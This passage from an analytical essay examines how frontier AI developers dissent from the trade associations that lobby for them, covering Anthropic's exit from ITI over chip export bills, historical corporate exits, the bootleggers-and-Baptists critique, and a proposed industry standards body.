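Some of what they want would put new demands on AI developers. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses using their models. Those businesses then have to manage risks nobody has told them about. They also worry that the government could order a developer to shut a model down after an incident, which might disrupt any company that had built it into a critical system.

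A bank could want stricter reporting rules than OpenAI or Google does, but oppose a shutdown rule that a safety-minded developer would accept. A broad association such as the US Chamber of Commerce would struggle to represent both banks and AI developers in detail. It could oppose a patchwork of state laws but say much less about who should receive incident reports.

The council complained that Washington had mostly listened to technology companies, not that any association had ignored its members. Still, each of these seven companies could afford to lobby alone, and they evidently thought the existing associations weren't enough. The letters against SB 1047 and SB 315 claimed to defend businesses well beyond the AI developers, and some of the largest of those businesses now want to speak for themselves.

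## Leaving an association as a political signal

A company that objects to its trade association's lobbying can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice," which means staying and arguing for change.

Hirschman's book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railway, which served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway's managers no longer heard from the people most likely to complain. The government covered the losses, so the managers could also ignore the lost fares.

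The members of a trade association who are most bothered by its position have the strongest reason to leave, and they are also the most likely to have argued against it. Their departure hurts the association only if it needs their dues or their names.

Hirschman used loyalty to explain why people stay and argue when they could leave. Loyal members give their objections time to work, and others listen because these members might eventually leave. A company may stay for more practical reasons, such as access to an association's state offices, but the effect is similar.

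Hirschman also pointed out that some exits are incomplete. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in the public schools. Likewise, a company that leaves an association is still affected by the laws the association helps to pass or defeat.

### What makes an exit believable

Leaving an association can also show outsiders what a company wants. It works best as a costly signal, an act that is believable because anyone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which a degree shows ability because less able people find it harder to earn.

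Suppose an association is fighting a safety bill. Leaving would cost a member $1 million in lost services but earn it $3 million in goodwill from customers and staff who believe the member supports the bill. A member that actually supports the bill comes out at least $2 million ahead by leaving.

A member that secretly opposes the bill loses more by leaving. If the bill would cost it $50 million, and its dues and staff raise the association's chance of defeating the bill by 10 percentage points, leaving adds an expected cost of $5 million. That turns a $2 million gain from leaving into a $3 million loss, so the member stays. Outsiders can therefore believe that a company that leaves does not secretly oppose the bill.

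If the secret opponent's contribution adds only two points, leaving costs it $1 million in influence and $1 million in services. That $2 million total is less than the $3 million in goodwill, so it leaves too, and outsiders learn nothing from its exit.

This gives four things to check:

- **A named policy reason.** Companies also leave associations to save money or after a merger, so an unexplained exit says little about policy.
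- **Timing before a decision.** After the vote, a secret opponent no longer needs the association's help and can leave cheaply.
- **A real loss of access or services.** This loss falls on supporters and opponents of the bill alike, so it doesn't show which side a company is on. But if the services in the example were worth $4 million, goodwill alone wouldn't justify leaving, and the company would have to care about the bill itself.
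- **No continued funding of the same position elsewhere.** A secret opponent could otherwise leave one association and send its money to another that is fighting the same bill.

### The US Chamber of Commerce, 2009

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and the Senate was due to take up the issue. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and one of its officials proposed a public hearing on climate science. He compared the hearing to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which a Tennessee teacher was prosecuted for teaching evolution.

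That September, the utilities PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon announced that they would give up their Chamber memberships. Apple resigned in October with immediate effect, writing that it supported regulating emissions and was frustrated that the Chamber opposed it. Nike left the Chamber's board but remained a member.

These exits do well on reason and timing. PG&E and Exelon also belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups that lobbied for a cap, so they were funding the other side. Both had a commercial interest in a cap. Exelon ran the country's largest fleet of nuclear plants, which would have become more profitable if coal and gas plants had to pay for their emissions. Apple had less to gain directly from a cap, but it sold to consumers who might like its position.

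The Chamber's president, Tom Donohue, replied that Apple was giving up a chance to help shape the Chamber's approach. In November 2009 the Chamber praised the outline of a compromise that Senators John Kerry and Lindsey Graham had proposed. But in February 2010 it went to court to challenge the federal government's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for regulating them. The Senate abandoned its climate bill that summer without a vote. The Chamber didn't endorse a market-based climate policy until 2021.

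### ALEC, 2012 and 2014

In September 2014, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said on public radio that funding ALEC had been a mistake and accused the group of "literally lying" about climate change. Google let its membership lapse at the end of the year. Microsoft had already left that summer, and Facebook said it was unlikely to renew.

ALEC's chief executive, Lisa Nelson, blamed pressure from left-leaning groups that she said confused free-market policies with climate denial. The next year, ALEC's lawyers threatened to sue two campaign groups that had accused it of denying climate change. ALEC continued to oppose federal limits on power plant emissions.

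Schmidt gave a clear reason for leaving ALEC, but Google's exit wasn't tied to a particular vote, and he said the company had joined over an unrelated issue. Google's continued funding of similar groups also weakens the exit as a political signal. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Google had given money to more than a dozen organisations that campaigned against climate legislation or questioned the need for it, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Google replied that sponsoring a group didn't mean endorsing its whole agenda. That is plausible for a company that needs allies on many issues, but Google could have defended its ALEC membership in the same way.

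An earlier wave of exits had more effect. Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Kraft, McDonald's and others left ALEC in 2012, after the shooting of the Florida teenager Trayvon Martin drew attention to its model bill on self-defence. That April, ALEC closed the task force responsible for the bill. Internal documents that the Guardian published in 2013 showed that ALEC had lost more than 60 companies in two years, and that its income in the first half of 2013 was over a third lower than it had expected.

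ALEC stopped working on an issue that most of its corporate members didn't need it to address. Energy policy mattered more to the members that remained, which may be why ALEC kept its position on it after Google left.

### BP in 2020 and Total in 2021

In February 2020 BP reviewed its membership of 30 associations and left three. It disagreed with the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers and the Western States Petroleum Association over carbon pricing, and with the Western Energy Alliance over federal rules on methane leaks.

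But BP remained a dues-paying member of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil association. API supported the Trump administration's plan to roll back those methane rules, a position BP had just objected to. BP had also been the largest donor to a 2018 campaign that defeated a carbon fee in Washington state, although it said it opposed the measure's design, not carbon pricing itself.

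None of the three associations changed course in any obvious way. The refiners' association later challenged federal limits on car emissions in court. The Western Energy Alliance sued over President Biden's pause on new oil and gas leases the day he ordered it.

Total, the French oil company, announced in January 2021 that it would leave API. It cited API's support for weaker methane rules, its part in a campaign against subsidies for electric cars, and its backing for politicians who opposed the Paris Agreement. Total probably gave up little by leaving, because it had a smaller business in the United States than BP and outsiders can buy API's technical standards.

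API nevertheless changed its position by the end of March 2021, endorsing a carbon price and saying it would accept direct federal regulation of methane. But Biden had taken office days after Total's announcement, and BP, Shell and ExxonMobil, which all favoured a carbon price, were still members. API may have been responding to the new government or to pressure from those members rather than to Total's departure. It later opposed a fee on methane emissions, so it accepted only part of what Total wanted.

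| Exit | Decision pending | Same position funded elsewhere | Association's next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E and Exelon from the US Chamber, 2009 | Senate climate bill | No sign of it | Praised a compromise, then challenged the basis for emissions rules |
| Google from ALEC, 2014 | None named | Yes, through other groups | Kept its position and threatened critics |
| BP from three oil associations, 2020 | Methane rollback | Yes, through API | No clear change |
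| Total from API, 2021 | New president's climate policies | Unclear | Endorsed a carbon price, opposed a methane fee |

### The lack of systematic evidence

These are some of the best-known exits, and any such list misses companies that left quietly. There doesn't seem to be an event study of how investors react when a company leaves an association over policy. The negative average return after the 2011 ALEC leak suggests that shareholders could benefit when a company ends a controversial membership, but investors may already know about the membership by the time the company leaves publicly.

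The airline experiment is more discouraging for a company that hopes to impress customers by leaving, because an airline in the experiment could get credit for supporting the climate proposals while remaining a member. Legislators and employees know more about what an association does, so they may pay more attention to an exit.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

The chip bills that divided Anthropic and ITI had strong support in Congress before the dispute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports them. The committee later advanced the MATCH Act too. By mid-July, all three were set to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks' office.

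The bills control different parts of the chip trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their terms as of early December.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |
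| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, with 150 days for allied governments to adopt matching controls |

In a letter asking Congress to drop the bills, ITI argued that they would hurt American dominance in world markets and called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity", Axios reported. A year earlier, in September 2025, ITI had also objected to the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. It told Congress that the bill was overly broad and would strain the agency that issues export licences (ITI, 2025).

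Anthropic left ITI the week after the 2026 letter because of the group's efforts to block the three bills. An ITI spokesperson confirmed this, but said its members were "aligned" in thinking the bills would undermine American technology and that the position had widespread support in other business sectors.

ITI's members also include Nvidia, whose sales the bills would limit most directly. "Broad consensus" could mean that most members objected, or that Nvidia objected strongly and the others had no reason to resist. One member resigned over the letter, which is hard to reconcile with ITI's description of its members as aligned, unless it meant only those that remained.

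Anthropic's exit does fairly well on the four tests. Its reason concerned three named bills, and it left before the Senate returned on 14 September, while the defence bill was still waiting for a vote. The public record doesn't show it moving its money to another opponent of export controls, and it had donated to Public First Action, which supports those controls. But Anthropic has also joined TechNet, and without knowing what TechNet told Congress about the bills, outsiders can't rule out that some of Anthropic's dues paid for the same argument.

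Anthropic's losses are harder to judge. It may again want help like the letter ITI wrote during Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, but it would now have no say in whether ITI wrote another. The dispute also set Anthropic against Nvidia, which supplies chips for its models and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. But a company of Anthropic's size can replace most of an association's services.

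### How export controls could help Anthropic

Anthropic's supporters can defend the bills on safety and security grounds. FDD Action (2026), which organised a coalition letter supporting the bills in June, warned that China was catching up in AI through smuggling, remote access to chips and distillation. If advanced AI could help a hostile military, denying that military the best chips would reduce the danger and might give developers more time to make their models safe.

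The same controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which offer cheap models with downloadable weights. The controls could also make it easier for Anthropic, which buys enormous amounts of computing power, to get chips. According to American Compass, the AI OVERWATCH Act would allow some exports only if they didn't reduce American supply or computing capacity. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it wouldn't lose any chip sales.

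Commercial interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's exit from ITI. OpenAI would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors and a larger supply of chips, and Google would in part, yet both apparently stayed. They may have had other interests to protect. Google, for instance, rents out computing power abroad and could find new rules on remote access burdensome. Anthropic could also have stayed, supported the bills in its own name and received the same commercial benefits if they passed. Leaving makes more sense if the company cared about the policy itself or wanted credit from its staff and from legislators who favour export controls.

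### The bills by December

When Anthropic left, the main obstacle to the bills was arguably the defence bill they were attached to. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version in July over the war in Iran, and the House had passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Axios reported that the White House had given technical help with the chip provisions, but in late August Semafor still listed the White House among their opponents.

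In November Nvidia was drawn into a scandal over whether its chips had been smuggled to China. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that the scandal would help the three bills. The administration remained reluctant to go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no more restrictions were needed on older Nvidia chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

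Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He opened a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

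Faisal reports that the bills needed only Scott's approval to join the defence package, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a complete ban. As of 5 December, Congress had not voted on the final package.

ITI had so far failed to get the bills removed, but Anthropic's exit probably wasn't the reason. The bills were in the Senate package before Anthropic left, and the scandal gave undecided senators a much stronger reason to support them. At most, the exit let supporters reply that the technology industry wasn't united.

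No other frontier AI developer appears to have left an association over policy or joined a new one since September. The main new association that autumn, America's AI Deployer Council, represents companies that use AI.

### The voice an association loses

Leaving can make an association's position worse from the leaver's point of view. In the earlier example of five firms that prefer safety rules of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the simple average is 5. If the strictest firm leaves, the average falls to 4.

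That association would still narrowly prefer a bill at level 7 to no rule. But the firm that wants 7 is now the strictest member and may find the association less worth its dues. If it leaves too, the average drops to 3, which is closer to no rule than to the bill, so the exit of two supporters has turned the association against the bill.

One exit is enough if the most reluctant firm has half the influence and the others share the rest equally. The association's position then falls from 3.5, where it was undecided between the bill and no rule, to 3. If positions require unanimity, however, the strictest firm's exit doesn't change what the association can support, because the most reluctant firm still sets the limit at 2.

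A company that leaves an association also takes its dues with it. If the five firms paid equal dues, the association would lose a fifth of its budget, so it would be more opposed to strict rules but less able to fight them. Leaving helps the company only if the loss of its dues matters more than the loss of its influence inside the association. That is more likely when several companies leave together, as they did from ALEC in 2012, or when the association was already ignoring the company.

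On chips, ITI was evidently ignoring Anthropic, or at least had decided it could do without Anthropic as a member. Anthropic may have had more influence on other subjects. ITI will probably lobby on any federal bill that preempts state AI laws, and Google and OpenAI can help decide its position, but Anthropic no longer can.

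## Whether a safety-focused AI developer can dissent credibly as a member

An AI developer can ask for strict safety rules in public while paying dues to an association that lobbies against them. A sceptic could argue that its public statements then count for little:

1. The developer's dues pay for lobbying against rules it says it wants.
2. Legislators treat the association's position as the industry's.
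3. Outsiders can't check whether the developer argued against that position inside the association.
4. Public dissent by a paying member is therefore cheap, so a developer that didn't want the rules could do it too.

### How well the argument holds up

A developer's dues do help fund lobbying it opposes, but the sums may be small. Suppose a developer pays an association $500,000 a year, and the association spends a tenth of its budget fighting safety rules. The developer's share of that lobbying is $50,000 a year. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action was 400 times that amount.

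The developer may be paying for other benefits, such as early warning of state bills or support in an unrelated dispute. Support doesn't always require membership, though. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that CCIA publicly voiced concern after a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had a sufficient basis for identifying Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is not among CCIA's recorded members.

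Legislators don't have to treat an association's position as the whole industry's. Illinois enacted SB 315 over the objections of five associations, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. When a member disagrees publicly, a bill's sponsor can cite that disagreement in response to the association's letter. This is less effective with a part-time legislator who has read only the letter.

The sceptic is mostly right that outsiders can't check what a member said in private. ITI publicly acknowledged Anthropic's disagreement over the chip bills only when the company was leaving. A member that stays can still soften an association's position, as in the earlier example of five firms. TechNet's fairly mild objection to SB 315 may be a real case of this, but outsiders can't tell who moderated it, and a member that did nothing could claim the credit.

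Even if the first three claims were true, public dissent could still cost a developer more than it earned. Suppose a developer secretly opposes a bill that would cost it $50 million, and endorsing the bill would earn it $3 million in goodwill. If the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, it costs the developer $5 million on average, so the developer would do better to keep quiet.

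If the developer's dues also help the association lower the bill's chances by 2 points, the net effect is an 8-point increase, which costs the developer $4 million, still more than the goodwill is worth. A secret opponent would gain by endorsing the bill and paying the association to fight it only if the dues cancelled more than 4 of the 10 points. If the bill is certain to fail, endorsing it costs the developer nothing, whether or not the developer belongs to an association.

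A member can therefore dissent credibly, as long as it supports a specific bill that might pass and does so early enough to matter.

Dissent can also harm a company politically. Anthropic's lobbying against a ban on state AI laws angered White House officials in 2025. But dissent may do little commercial harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, described the company as the odd one out in nearly every AI policy dispute and still the world's most valuable start-up. If customers and staff reward Anthropic for disagreeing with its peers, its disagreement is weaker evidence of sincerity.

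### Seven ways to dissent

The table runs from the weakest evidence of sincerity to the strongest, other things being equal.

| Form of dissent | Example | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private objection | Nike, which said in 2009 that it would argue for climate legislation inside the US Chamber's committees | Outsiders can't check it |
| General statement | The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 2026 | Companies that disagree about laws can all sign |
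| Public position on a named bill before the vote | Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 | Costs little if the bill asks for little or is sure to fail |
| Recorded reservation in the association's letter | Footnotes in European associations' position papers | Needs the association's consent |
| Withheld dues | The US Congress, which held back part of the country's United Nations contributions in the 1980s | Invisible unless the member announces it |
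| Rival association | PG&E and the US Climate Action Partnership | A company can fund both sides |
| Departure | Anthropic and ITI | Shows a view only on the disputed policy |

The Joint Commitment shows why general statements rank near the bottom. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point plan, which is built around independent audits and internal controls, after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories disagree about which laws they want, so readers can learn little from a signature about whether a company would support an audit law.

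A member's reservation printed in the association's letter reaches the same legislators at the same time as the argument it disputes. The association has to agree to print something that weakens its case, so the member may have to use up some goodwill to get it included. No AI developer appears to have had such a reservation printed. NetChoice's notice that its testimony may not reflect every member's views doesn't count, because it doesn't identify a member or a disagreement.

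A member can put pressure on an organisation by withholding dues while keeping its place in it. The US Congress used this tactic to try to win more say over the United Nations budget for the countries that paid most, and in 1986 the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on budget decisions. A trade association could expel a member that didn't pay, unless it needed that member's name. No AI developer is known to have withheld dues for this purpose.

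Founding a rival association takes more money and staff time than leaving one, but a company can do it while still paying its old association, so departure comes last in the table. The order can change with the facts. For example, leaving an association the company hardly used would be weaker evidence than an early endorsement of a bill that would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

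Some critics suspect the opposite, that a developer really does want the safety rules because they would hurt its competitors. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance between groups that support the same rule for moral and commercial reasons. Baptists had moral reasons for supporting laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they removed legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers could profit without having to defend them.

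Yandle's idea also helps explain why some rules take an odd form. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal power plants had to install equipment to remove sulphur even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but a limit on emissions could have achieved that. The equipment rule also protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, from competition with cleaner western coal.

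Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can gain from a rule it also has to follow. Suppose a rule costs a developer 10 cents per subscription and its competitors $1. If the competitors raise their prices and the market price goes up 50 cents, the developer earns 40 cents more on every subscription it keeps. It gains from the rule as long as the price rises by more than its own costs and it doesn't lose too many customers.

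Audits can have this effect because much of their cost doesn't depend on a developer's size. A $10 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but about 1.7% for one that earns $600 million.

A developer's support for a safety rule looks more like bootlegging if the rule:

- requires what the developer already does and its competitors don't
- has large fixed costs and no exemption for small companies
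- restricts a business model that only its competitors use, such as releasing open-weight models

A developer's support for a safety rule looks less self-interested if the rule spares small companies, exposes the developer to lawsuits, or lets the government stop its most profitable product. The developer with the most capable model would probably be the first to have a release blocked.

SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its requirements, so Anthropic's endorsement and OpenAI's later support are poor evidence of a plan to burden start-ups. But the law's revenue threshold doesn't protect mid-sized competitors just above it, and Anthropic already did most of what the law requires. Tougher proposals raise the same questions about motive. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted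 new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Developers may also want rules because they dislike improvised government controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier AI companies complained that the Trump administration's improvised controls on models were more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Developers could value a predictable law even if it didn't hurt their competitors or make anyone safer.

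### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft lets readers compare what the company asked for in private with what it had said in public.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also preempt some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

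Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics found Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves without a licence and take payment from the developers they checked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. In June, Anthropic had called for licensing evaluators and letting the government block models that failed testing.

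Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Congress had been slow to act, so a less demanding bill might have had a better chance of passing. Going to court would also protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic had reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. The company told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The draft fits the suspicion that Anthropic wants less regulation than its public statements suggest. It fits the bootlegger theory less well, because weak rules do little to raise competitors' costs. It also shows that a company doesn't need a trade association to ask for something quietly.

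### A separate body for frontier developers

Frontier AI developers could avoid these disputes through an organisation of their own, without the retailers, chipmakers and small software companies that belong to broader associations. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest, but it doesn't lobby on bills.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his call, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

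*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies planned to launch the authority by early 2027. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine and expel its members, most brokers must belong to it by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, and they then planned to go ahead without it. They had not set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

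According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. It would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Its organisers hadn't agreed whether it should run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's AI standards centre.

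Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to entry, especially if open-model developers did not help write its standards. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

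If the authority required audits, a member taking both sides of an issue would be easier to spot. OpenAI, for example, would be helping to run an audit system while paying dues to BSA, which has opposed state audit laws. But associations could also cite the authority as a reason not to pass any law. Legislators could better judge the intentions of the authority's members by whether those members supported making its standards compulsory, with an outside regulator able to overrule them.

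### Lobbying together and slowing down together

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slower pace, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several companies mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

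*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI could jointly ask Congress to delay every powerful new model by six months, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects joint petitioning. The doctrine wouldn't protect a promise they made to each other to delay for six months without a law.

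Similar public statements don't prove an agreement. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought those conversations had yet to happen. The plaintiffs can answer that he knew the legal risk, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work on giving the public confidence in their safety. But that work could mean shared tests as easily as a shared slowdown.

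A safety pact is hard to distinguish from a cartel because both solve the same problem. Each developer may fear that if it slows down alone, the others will overtake it. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) describes the planned standards body as a possible answer to this fear. The competing firms Olson describes face the same problem when they want to cut output and raise prices. An agreement to slow AI could protect the public from a dangerous model, but it could also spare the leading companies the cost of competing.

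The companies' requests for an antitrust exemption have made officials more suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That article describes the exemption as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Some senators had nonetheless tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

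Existing law may already let AI companies cooperate on much of their safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that it gives them several ways to do so, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Sharing test methods or incident reports is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because it leaves each company free to compete.

A developer can prove on its own, without an exemption, that it is serious about slowing down. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. That is only a promise, but outsiders can check it against OpenAI's later releases.

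### The five developers compared

The table applies the ranking to the five developers' public record on safety rules and, for Anthropic, chip controls.

| Developer | Strongest step on record | Self-interested reading | Favourable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Departure, over chips; support for named safety bills | Chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors, and its draft federal bill was weaker than its public proposals | It left ITI before the vote and endorsed SB 53 when no other frontier developer was on the list of supporters |
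| OpenAI | Support for named bills, including Illinois' SB 315 | It uses laws it can accept to argue against stricter ones, as in Massachusetts | It publicly contradicted BSA after AI capabilities jumped |
| Google | General statements, including the Joint Commitment | It proposes a body it would help to run while associations it has ties to fight state laws | It may sincerely think one national testing system would work better |
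| Microsoft | General warnings about AI safety | It can leave opposition to audit laws to BSA | It may agree with BSA that audit standards should be national |
| Meta | The Joint Commitment | It signed a voluntary promise while resisting a body that might constrain it | It has been fairly open about its doubts, and smaller developers share some of them |

Anthropic ranks highest, but its departure concerned export controls and is weak evidence of whether it would accept strict rules on its own models. On safety bills, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached the third step. Anthropic reached it earlier, with SB 53, while OpenAI endorsed California's two 2026 audit bills only after the legislature had passed them.

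Google publicly opposed a safety bill in Massachusetts. That was also informative, since a company that opposes a popular rule in its own name isn't using an association to hide its position. Meta has made fewer public demands for strict rules than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it has less to explain when an association opposes them. But Meta signed a commitment to independent audits, which raises the question of whether it agrees with NetChoice, which asked Illinois to veto an audit bill.

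None of the five companies appears to have had a reservation printed in an association's letter on AI safety. OpenAI could ask for one the next time BSA opposes an audit bill, and so could Microsoft if it disagrees with BSA. Google and Meta could ask the same of NetChoice. Each company could keep its membership and the services it pays for, and legislators would know that the association's objection wasn't unanimous.
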